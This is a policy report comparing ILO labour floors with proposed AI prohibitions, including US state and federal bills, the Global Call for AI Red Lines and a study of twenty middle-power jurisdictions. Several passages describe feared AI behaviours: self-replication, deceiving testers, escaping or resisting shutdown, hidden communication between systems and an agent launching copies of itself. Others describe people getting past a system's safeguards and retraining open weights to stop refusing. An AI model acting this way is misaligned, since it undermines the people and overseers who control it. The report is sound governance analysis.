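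The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, is an example of a small developer with reason for care. In 2025 it released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA with about 2 × 10^24 operations. Its researchers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. SB 53 would not have required that precaution or stopped somebody else from training a similar model without it.

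Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, and lawmakers may reasonably want information first from the companies most likely to discover new dangers.

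Exempting small developers also makes more sense for process duties than for prohibitions. Writing a framework, running evaluations and staffing an incident desk take roughly as much work in a company of ten as in one of a thousand, so a duty to do all three could put the smaller one out of business. A ban on knowingly releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons would not burden most small developers, because they neither have such a model nor want to build one. It would become a burden only if every developer had to prove in advance that its model is safe. New York's legislators, like the EU's, could have applied a narrow ban to everyone and kept the process duties for large companies. Criminal law and negligence law still apply to small developers, but neither requires them to look for catastrophic dangers before release.

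### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress had three serious proposals before it by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but Congresswoman Lori Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

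| Bill | Prohibition | Numeric level | Process duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government can block a dangerous model | None, since it sets no binding safety standards | Evaluation by independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | Depends on what the regulator requires for approval | Evaluation by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | The government could write one into its safety standards or limit how fast capabilities grow | Testing by government evaluators inside companies, safety frameworks, incident reports |

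The prohibitions in these bills mostly depend on an official's decision. Forced labour is illegal whether or not an inspector has visited, but under FRONTIER a company could lawfully release a dangerous model until an official ordered it not to. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, instead requires approval before release, so how much it protects people depends on how strict the standard for approval is.

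The SAFE AI draft comes closest to requiring a level of safety, because models would have to meet government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies state and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit is numeric, but it controls speed, so a company could develop its models slowly and still release a dangerous one. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, though a start-up with $10 million in the bank could not pay for $1 billion of damage. Except for emergency orders to halt a model, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

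Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which uses numbers to limit the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that it would cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. SB 53 uses similar figures to decide which dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would stop the government from acting on anything smaller. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was.

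Some politicians want a plain prohibition. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. Others want to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. In November a panel that Newsom had commissioned recommended that California take the power to "cap" it. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would end the exemption based on size. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who supports the report, described the cap as a ban. But a cap above zero would permit some self-improvement, and somebody would have to choose the amount.

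California may act before Congress does. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Federal bills introduced in December lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will be more receptive, since the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

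## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: a proposed list of universal prohibitions

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things that no AI developer or user may do. Their appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is the AI proposal closest in form to the ILO's core labour list, because it would prohibit kinds of conduct in every country instead of setting levels of safety. The campaigners have only suggested what the list might contain, and governments had not agreed on one by early December 2026.

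### From Beijing to the United Nations

The campaign builds on a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, took part. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed that no AI system should:

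- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

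The prohibition on deception helps enforce the other four, because a test is of little use if the system can deceive the tester. None of the five prohibitions contains a number, but the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" all express degree.

Enforcing the red lines would involve numbers. The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. They also wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example with "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. Losing this access is a much stronger sanction than the ILO has, and it resembles the link between trade and labour rights that poor countries resisted in the 1990s.

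The Beijing list covered only what AI systems do or can do. A March 2025 World Economic Forum paper also covered how people use them, as does the Global Call.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which manage the campaign, launched it on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but neither company is listed among the organisations. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is listed, but signing an open letter requires very little of a company, and Z.ai was late in publishing the safety framework required by its Seoul promise.

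The signatories want an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. In their own plan, the campaigners hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations by that date, or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them. That plan was more realistic, since treaties usually take years to negotiate.

The campaigners describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, which is roughly how the ILO's members arrived at their core list. They also want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. Naming that body at the start could avoid a long dispute like the ILO's over who may interpret the right to strike.

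### The London session

The most detailed attempt to fill in the list took place in London on 4 December 2025, at a meeting called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of national AI safety institutes, leading AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO. They spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name, and identified seven areas in which some risks are unacceptable:

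- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The particular red lines they discussed had notable support but not full consensus.

Three of these areas appear in every major list: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. They are in the Beijing statement, among the six areas that came up at all of the campaign's later workshops, and among the four that the IPU, the association of national parliaments, named for a session on extreme AI risks. The same campaign convened all the workshops, so their agreement is weaker than the independent confirmation the campaigners take it to be. But the Beijing scientists had chosen these three subjects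 before the campaign existed, so these subjects are the best candidates for a core list.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The campaigners sort their ten examples into six uses and four behaviours, but they define behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which confuses behaviours with capabilities. The table instead sorts the proposals by what would break the rule: a person's conduct, a system's action, or the mere existence or release of a system capable of that action.

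| What the rule bans | IDAIS | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples) | The Future Society (London session) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | None | Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch; killing without human control; mass surveillance and social scoring; passing AI off as human; making sexual images of children; manipulating whole populations | Letting AI decide criminal sentences; political surveillance; giving AI control of power grids or water systems; attacking people without human control |
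| Behaviours | Seeking power; helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Encouraging self-harm; helping to develop such weapons; updating its own weights while in use |
| Capabilities | Copying or improving itself; autonomous cyberattacks; consistent deception | Copying or improving itself; attacking critical infrastructure; escaping shutdown | "Superhuman persuasion"; hidden communication with other systems; triggering a nuclear launch; making sexual images of children |

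Whether a red line prohibits a use of AI or a type of system can matter more than its subject. The Call's example on child abuse images prohibits using AI to make them, while the London participants wanted to prohibit deploying any advanced system able to make them. The London version could outlaw ordinary image generators. EU lawmakers avoided this problem in 2026 by requiring adequate safeguards instead.

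The Call's examples also have very different legal foundations. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The campaigners note that all 193 UNESCO members adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. That text is only a recommendation, and some of those governments run large surveillance systems. The line on self-replication is based on scientists' opinions. The campaigners also cite company frameworks as red lines already in operation, including OpenAI's rule for models at its "Critical" level, but OpenAI has since released a model at that level.

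### Obstacles in the drafting

The London participants struggled to define "material" manipulation. One proposal was to keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or make users romantically attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of them. They suggested measuring this with uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with an AI system's help, and what the system achieves alone. If a skilled campaigner changed the minds of 30% of listeners in such a study and a chatbot changed the minds of 36%, somebody would still have to decide whether the six-point difference was material.

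Self-improvement also happens by degrees, so the participants expected any limit on it to look arbitrary. They proposed a ban on systems that update their own weights while in use, which would be clearer because an engineer can check whether a system does this. But the ban matches the danger poorly, because read literally it could prohibit a spam filter that learns from each message while allowing an AI system to design a far more capable successor, as long as the successor was trained separately.

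A requirement of human control over weapons could be reduced to rubber-stamping. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each. Her government could truthfully report that a human approved every strike, and an outside inspector would find it very hard to show that the officer had exercised no judgement.

The participants also expected governments to claim national security exemptions, much as states excluded military service from the definition of forced labour. There is already some evidence of this pressure. According to the campaigners, in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A treaty that left such decisions to each contractor would protect people only as long as the contractor kept refusing.

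Because of these obstacles, most participants preferred small steps through procurement rules, model laws that countries could adapt, and existing treaties. They warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. One proposal was for governments to set acceptable levels of risk and license independent organisations to check that developers met them. This approach would bring back the numeric levels that a flat prohibition is supposed to avoid.

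### What national laws already prohibit

The ILO could build its 1998 Declaration on conventions that many states had already ratified. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI negotiators also have existing rules to build on. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which it counts as one jurisdiction.

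The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to its particular risks. An AI model helped them find relevant provisions in many of these texts, and a researcher checked each provision against the original. They also recorded full searches that found nothing, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had examined. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

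Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 applied to a use of AI, 24 to a capability, and 13 to a harmful outcome, regardless of design or intention. About half of the bans on uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

The laws gave the least coverage to the three subjects that recur in the experts' lists. The researchers found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking. They found more on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of these came from the Emirates, where only two of the provisions studied were binding. The wording also varied. Emirati ethics guidelines prohibit systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans, while an Australian state asks about limits on self-replication and an off switch. India calls for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and under the EU's voluntary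 code, a company should not proceed when it judges the risk unacceptable. No prohibition in the study specified a capability level at which it would take effect.

The strictest bans were often the hardest to enforce. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 named no way of detecting a breach. Conditional bans more often named one, because they tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that could evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results. No law made any of these bodies responsible for monitoring breaches of a prohibition.

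The study's jurisdictions are not a representative sample, and none of them can easily regulate a model while a company is building it, which may explain much of the preference for banning uses. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the United States or China might accept. The study also excluded military and national security rules, along with general laws that don't address AI. A law that makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon by any means also covers doing so with a chatbot, but the study would not count it. The single prohibition it found on such weapons therefore understates how much the law already forbids.

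Schwab and colleagues contrast these laws with an international debate that they see as mostly about capabilities. The Global Call doesn't fit that contrast neatly, because six of its ten examples are bans on uses. Negotiators could draw on existing law for those bans, since governments already punish fraud, child abuse images and unlawful surveillance. Governments can often extend an existing offence to cover AI, as many have done, and they have police and regulators who investigate such conduct.

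A ban on dangerous capabilities would need a body that can test models before release and block those that fail, and hardly any country has one. Governments could begin to fix this without waiting for a treaty by giving their evaluation institutes legal powers or adding a means of detection to existing bans. Dubai's financial free zone did the latter in 2026, when it set up a certification scheme to support prohibitions it had adopted three years earlier.

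### Extending the weapons treaties

Several London participants wanted to rely on existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction and ask courts to apply them to AI, because they feared a new treaty would be weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires each party to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, so a court could plausibly conclude that a government must stop companies from releasing models that help people make these weapons.

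The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention AI, and a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen has not itself made a weapon. Companies could object that governments never agreed to regulate software this way. The dispute over the right to strike shows how long such an argument can last when a treaty does not address the issue. The convention also has no inspectorate, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. According to the campaigners, the chemical weapons organisation began listing ways people could misuse AI in a March 2026 report. That is a sensible place to start, since its staff know which kinds of help would matter to someone making a nerve agent.

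In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argued that technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. These efforts can build on existing law for weapons, but much less so for loss of control, which no widely ratified treaty addresses.

### Too vague, too early or too late

Many AI researchers who worry about the same dangers still doubt that red lines would work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities, leading AI companies and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether to set red lines for it.

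Some objected that a red line precise enough to measure would miss the danger. A regulator could ban any model that exceeds a certain score on a test of research skill, but a model might do well on the test and be useless in a laboratory, or the reverse. One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Others thought compliance would be too hard to verify. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, where outsiders would have trouble seeing them. Internal use also matters for drafting, because the Call's example on weapons of mass destruction forbids only the "deployment" of systems that help develop them. A company might argue that this doesn't cover a model used only by its own staff.

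The interviewees also worried that a limit set too early could block useful research and that one set too late would do nothing. One interviewee expected that any threshold chosen in advance would look silly in hindsight. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research.

These objections are strong against a ban on automated research, because it develops gradually and brings large benefits. They are much weaker against a ban on helping people make biological weapons, which hardly anyone will say in ten years came too soon. The interviews are also not evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. They also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is not necessarily a ban. Transparency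 rules need not compete with prohibitions, since regulators will find it easier to enforce a ban if companies have to report their activities.

In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supporters of the campaign respond to the criticism that red lines are vague by proposing a method for defining them. Policymakers first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. For self-replication, it would be acceptable for a system to restart on the same server after a crash, but not to copy itself to a stranger's computer to avoid being shut down. A coding agent that launches twenty copies of itself to finish a job faster, relying on a general permission its user gave months ago, would fall in the grey area. Regulators could decide that case and publish their reasons. The ILO's committees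 have clarified what counts as forced labour in much this way, though they had decades to do it and could learn from cases that had already happened.

The supporters want developers to demonstrate before release that their systems will stay within the red lines, but concede that for many current language models the answer is "probably they cannot". Nobody can reliably trace why these models produce a given output, and attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards. The supporters accept that developers who can't prove compliance must rethink their designs.

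This concession makes some of the proposed red lines much stricter than they look. If every developer had to prove that its model would never help with a weapon, however cleverly someone asked, governments would probably have to take most of today's leading models off the market. That would be hard to reconcile with the campaigners' assurance that red lines would allow safe innovation to continue. Governments could avoid the problem by accepting less than proof, but they would then have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

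Rules are easier to verify when they regulate what companies do instead of everything their models might do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had disconnected a risky training run from the internet without predicting how the finished model would answer every question. But these rules are process duties, so a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

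### Diplomacy in late 2026

The campaigners cite past treaties as evidence that rivals can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the ban on biological weapons during the Cold War, and smaller countries agreed to ban landmines without the largest military powers. The landmine treaty is a less helpful precedent for AI. A country that gives up its landmines makes its own fields safer even if the United States doesn't join, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries that produce the most capable models. Other countries could still refuse to let in models that broke the rules, as the Beijing scientists proposed. This would give developers a reason to comply, although a blocked model could still cause a pandemic from abroad.

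US-China relations gave mixed signals during the year. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) states one view of the summer's meetings in its title. By September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

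The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but described none, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even if both leaders meant it, the officer with 18 seconds per target could still count as "involved".

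Other governments have mostly asked for procedural duties. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

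These governments may have found testing easier to accept because it doesn't commit them to stopping anything. In 1998, the ILO's members instead agreed on what was forbidden and left most of the machinery for later. They could do so partly because no government wanted to defend forced labour in public. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be about as hard to oppose, so it is the prohibition most likely to win quick agreement. Limits on self-improvement would be harder to agree on because they would restrict work that the leading companies are already doing.

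In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. His deadline falls almost eleven months after the Global Call's. The G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December is the last summit on the campaign's calendar before the Call's deadline.

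## Applying one floor to AI developers of different capability

None of the labour and AI rules described so far contains an agreed maximum probability of catastrophe. Most of their numbers define who must comply or the minimum age for work. The rules differ more in who is responsible for finding breaches.

| Case | What it forbids | Where a number enters | Who finds a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 ILO Declaration | Denying the core rights, as principles | Nowhere | Nobody in particular; states report on themselves |
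| Forced labour | Work exacted by threat from someone who has not freely agreed to it | Nowhere, since the colonial-era limits lapsed | Inspectors and courts for employers, ILO committees for states |
| Child labour and workplace safety | Work below a minimum age, the worst forms of child labour, and sending workers back into imminent and serious danger | Ages from 12 to 18, but no accident rate | The same |
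| Right to strike | Laws that impair unions' activities, including strikes | Nowhere | ILO committees, with the International Court of Justice interpreting the treaty |
| EU AI Act | Ten practices, none aimed at mass-casualty weapons | 10^25 operations, for extra duties | National authorities and the AI Office |
| Seoul commitments and company frameworks | Going ahead with a model whose risk exceeds the company's own limit | Wherever the company chooses | Mostly the company |
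| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly breaking a published framework or lying about catastrophic risk | Computation, revenue, deaths and damage, for coverage | State officials, then courts |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Ten suggested uses and behaviours | Nowhere yet | An independent body that nobody has created |

The ban on forced labour comes closest to applying equally to everyone, and comparing it with the other cases suggests that the four conditions below explain why. These conditions, and the conclusions about particular AI bans, are this report's own analysis.

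### Four conditions for a shared floor

A prohibition can bind developers of every size on the same terms if:

- the conduct is within the developer's control
- compliance takes neither wealth nor advanced skill
- investigators can recognise a breach without measuring a level
- developers stay free to make their own choices above the floor

The ILO can ban employers outright from locking workers in their dormitories at night, because employers decide whether to do it. Employers only partly control whether anyone gets hurt at work, so for accidents the ILO requires reasonable precautions.

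The ILO let countries without enough schools start with a lower minimum working age, because keeping 14-year-olds out of work requires schools, whereas refraining from forced labour requires no equipment. UNSCEB (2024), the board that coordinates the United Nations agencies, has the same concern about AI and argues that rules should be proportionate because small firms have limited resources for compliance. However, a small firm would spend almost nothing to comply with a ban on something it has no wish to do.

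The condition about recognising a breach should allow numeric levels that can be measured reliably. An employer can check a minimum age against a birth certificate, but nobody can reliably measure a level such as the chance that a model will contribute to a pandemic.

The governments that accepted the 1998 Declaration valued their freedom above the floor because it left wages to them. An AI rule that only one kind of business could satisfy would determine which companies survive as well as which practices are acceptable.

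Not every core labour standard meets the conditions for a single floor. The duty to keep workplaces safe, for example, takes money and expertise to meet, and inspectors have to judge degrees of danger. A rule that fails a condition may still be worth having, but somebody has to supply what is missing, such as a test, a cut-off or the money to comply.

### Five bans and three developers

Consider three developers. The first trains the most capable models and runs them on its own servers. The second is some months behind and publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. The third is a firm of ten people who adapt downloaded models for hospitals.

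| Candidate ban | Frontier developer | Open-weight developer | Small firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Can refuse the work | Can refuse the work, but can't stop an army downloading its model | Can refuse the work | Holds as written |
| Knowingly supplying a biological or chemical weapons programme | Can close the account | Seldom knows who downloads its model | Can turn the customer away | Holds as written |
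| Hiding a serious incident | Sees many incidents itself | Mostly hears of them from others | Sees its own | Holds once the law lists the incidents |
| Releasing a model that gives meaningful help with mass-casualty weapons | Can test the model and withdraw it | Can test it but not withdraw it | Can't afford the test | Needs a test and a cut-off |
| Running a system that cannot be shut down | Can comply with planning | Can stop only its own copies | Can comply easily | Holds for a missing off switch; needs a test for systems that might resist |

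The nuclear ban meets all four conditions. It mostly binds the nine governments that have nuclear weapons, and a developer breaks it only by knowingly building or supplying a system to hold launch authority. Capability hardly matters, since a crude program in control of a missile could be more dangerous than an advanced model. If an army secretly gave launch authority to a model it had downloaded, the army would be in breach, not the model's developer. Inspectors might never get to see a command system, but if they did, they could check whether a launch requires a person to act. The ban would not cover an officer who approves whatever the system recommends, because how carefully an officer reviews a recommendation is a matter of degree.

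The ban on supplying weapons programmes should name only biological and chemical weapons. Including nuclear weapons would outlaw work for the American and French nuclear forces, and those governments would never agree. The Biological Weapons Convention already has 189 parties (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), so most states have accepted the underlying prohibition.

Because the ban covers only a developer that "knowingly" supplies a laboratory, each developer can control whether it complies, but the wording also gives a firm a reason not to ask who its customers are. Courts in many countries already treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and could do so here. The ban would restrain an open-weight developer least, because publishing a model is not knowingly supplying a particular laboratory. It would still apply if the developer sent engineers to help that laboratory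 adapt the model.

A ban on hiding serious incidents prohibits a deliberate choice, and reporting an incident might take a company only an afternoon. The difficulty is defining "serious". A law could list the events that count, such as a death, the theft of a model's weights, or a system breaking into someone else's computers, instead of using a scale of severity. A reporting deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, would add a number but would not set a level of safety. The ban covers only incidents a developer knows about, so a company that monitors its systems closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. This could discourage monitoring unless regulators are lenient with companies that report promptly.

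### When the ban depends on a test

A ban on releasing models that give "meaningful help" with mass-casualty weapons targets one of the most serious dangers, but it fails most of the conditions. The developer controls the release of a model but not what users later get from it, and someone has to measure how much help the model gives.

Suppose researchers give novices a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. With only a search engine, 5% succeed. With the model, 8% do. Whether three percentage points is "meaningful" is a policy choice, and even detecting the difference takes a large study. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group must be about

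7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,050

A ten-person firm could not run a laboratory study of 2,100 novices, and a large firm would struggle to. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would take only about 60 people in each group. The choice of cut-off therefore also determines what the test costs, and a stricter cut-off excludes more developers who can't afford to show that they meet it.

A system that passes a safety test may fail a later one. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system. Many got some, but no one got them in all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

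A frontier developer can respond to such a discovery by changing its safeguards or withdrawing the model. An open-weight developer can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing. A fair test of an open-weight model would therefore measure what it can do without its safeguards. Two developers with identical models could then get opposite results, and the ban would in effect determine who may publish weights.

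*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety. That is a good reason not to restrict open models in general, since outside researchers can study them more freely. It is a much weaker reason to publish a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because researchers could study that model under supervision.

A regulator could let the small firm rely on the original developer's test unless the firm has added training data relevant to weapons. In that case, a public laboratory could test the model for free. The ILO similarly gives technical help to states that accept a principle but lack the means to carry it out.

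Legislators could instead ban developers from releasing models they know to be dangerous. Even the small firm could comply without running a study, but so could any company that avoided testing its models. The ban would protect people only if developers also had to test their models, at least when those models might plausibly be dangerous.

### What counts as being able to shut a system down

The ban on systems that "cannot be shut down" could forbid anyone to run a system without a working way to stop it. The small firm could comply by keeping control of its account with a cloud provider. The frontier developer might have thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in several data centres, so it would have to plan and rehearse a shutdown. An inspector could watch the rehearsal. A time limit for the shutdown would make the rule clearer, but somebody would have to choose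 the number of minutes.

A law could also forbid systems that might resist being stopped, which is closer to what people fear. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman for a red line that would include AI systems "posing a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable". A system that has obeyed a hundred shutdown commands can still ignore the next, so regulators would need a test and would have to decide how much risk is "real".

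Either version must apply to the people who run a system. Requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of their models would outlaw open weights, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The ban also can't deal with dependence. A hospital might have a working off switch for the system that schedules its operating theatres but rely on the system too heavily to dare use it.

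### Where the comparison with labour fails

Any country can use forced labour, but some catastrophic AI practices are possible only for developers with capable models. The bans that held up best above cover conduct that requires little or no advanced AI, partly because the four conditions favour rules that mean the same thing whatever a developer's capability. A floor built on those conditions may therefore set the fewest requirements for the most dangerous practices.

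In labour law, a low floor protects poor countries from costs they can't afford. The AI developers who pose the greatest danger are mostly rich, so they have a much weaker claim to a low floor. But other developers soon gain the same dangerous abilities. Finke used an estimate that American models were about seven months ahead of China's. A ban that affects only two or three companies when it passes may affect hundreds a few years later, so it makes sense to write it for everyone from the start.

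A ban on creating risk also implies a limit on probability. The chance that releasing a capable model contributes to a catastrophe is never exactly zero, so a law against "creating a risk of catastrophe", read literally, would forbid every such release. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, so in practice the law forbids releases for which that chance exceeds some limit. Words such as "unreasonable", "significant" and "real" stand in for the limit. Legislators who don't give a figure leave the choice to a regulator or judge, who may not make it until after the release.

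The definition of forced labour doesn't include a chance of harm, though investigators may be unsure about facts such as whether a foreman kept the workers' passports. The ban on knowingly supplying a weapons programme falls somewhere between this and a rule based on the chance of harm, because a court must decide how sure the supplier had to be about its customer. Courts already make that kind of judgement in other criminal cases.

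Lawmakers could make a hidden limit visible, as Britain did for drink-driving. It was already an offence to drive while unfit through drink, but police and courts had to judge how impaired each driver was. In 1967 Parliament added a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. A laboratory can measure blood alcohol, and it is related to the probability of crashing. An AI law could similarly forbid the release of any model that scores above a set level on a named test. This would work less well than a blood test, because developers can train a model to score low while it stays just as dangerous. Finke points to a similar trade-off in treaties, where the conditions that are easiest to verify tend to capture the risk less accurately.

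Equal limits also don't produce equal total risk. If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, their combined yearly risk is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 in 100. Over ten years it rises to almost 1 in 10. Keeping the combined yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 would mean holding each of the ten developers to about 1 in 10,000, or each of a hundred developers to about 1 in 100,000.

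The ten developers' failures may not be independent. If all ten adapted the same flawed model, they might all fail in the same year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe could then stay near 1 in 1,000, but the catastrophe might be worse. For open-weight models, the relevant number is how many people run copies. Ten thousand people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, would together create a risk of about 1 in 100.

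Some people will break even a flat ban. If 999 employers in 1,000 obeyed a ban on forced labour, it would be a great success, because the remaining employer could harm only his own workers. But a single AI developer who broke a ban and helped cause a pandemic could kill people in every country, including those where everyone had obeyed it.

### What writers on AI have borrowed from the ILO

Proposals for international AI bodies often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists precedents from civil aviation, climate science, physics, health and finance. The ILO gets less attention, but *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, includes it among the example bodies for coordinating policy between countries.

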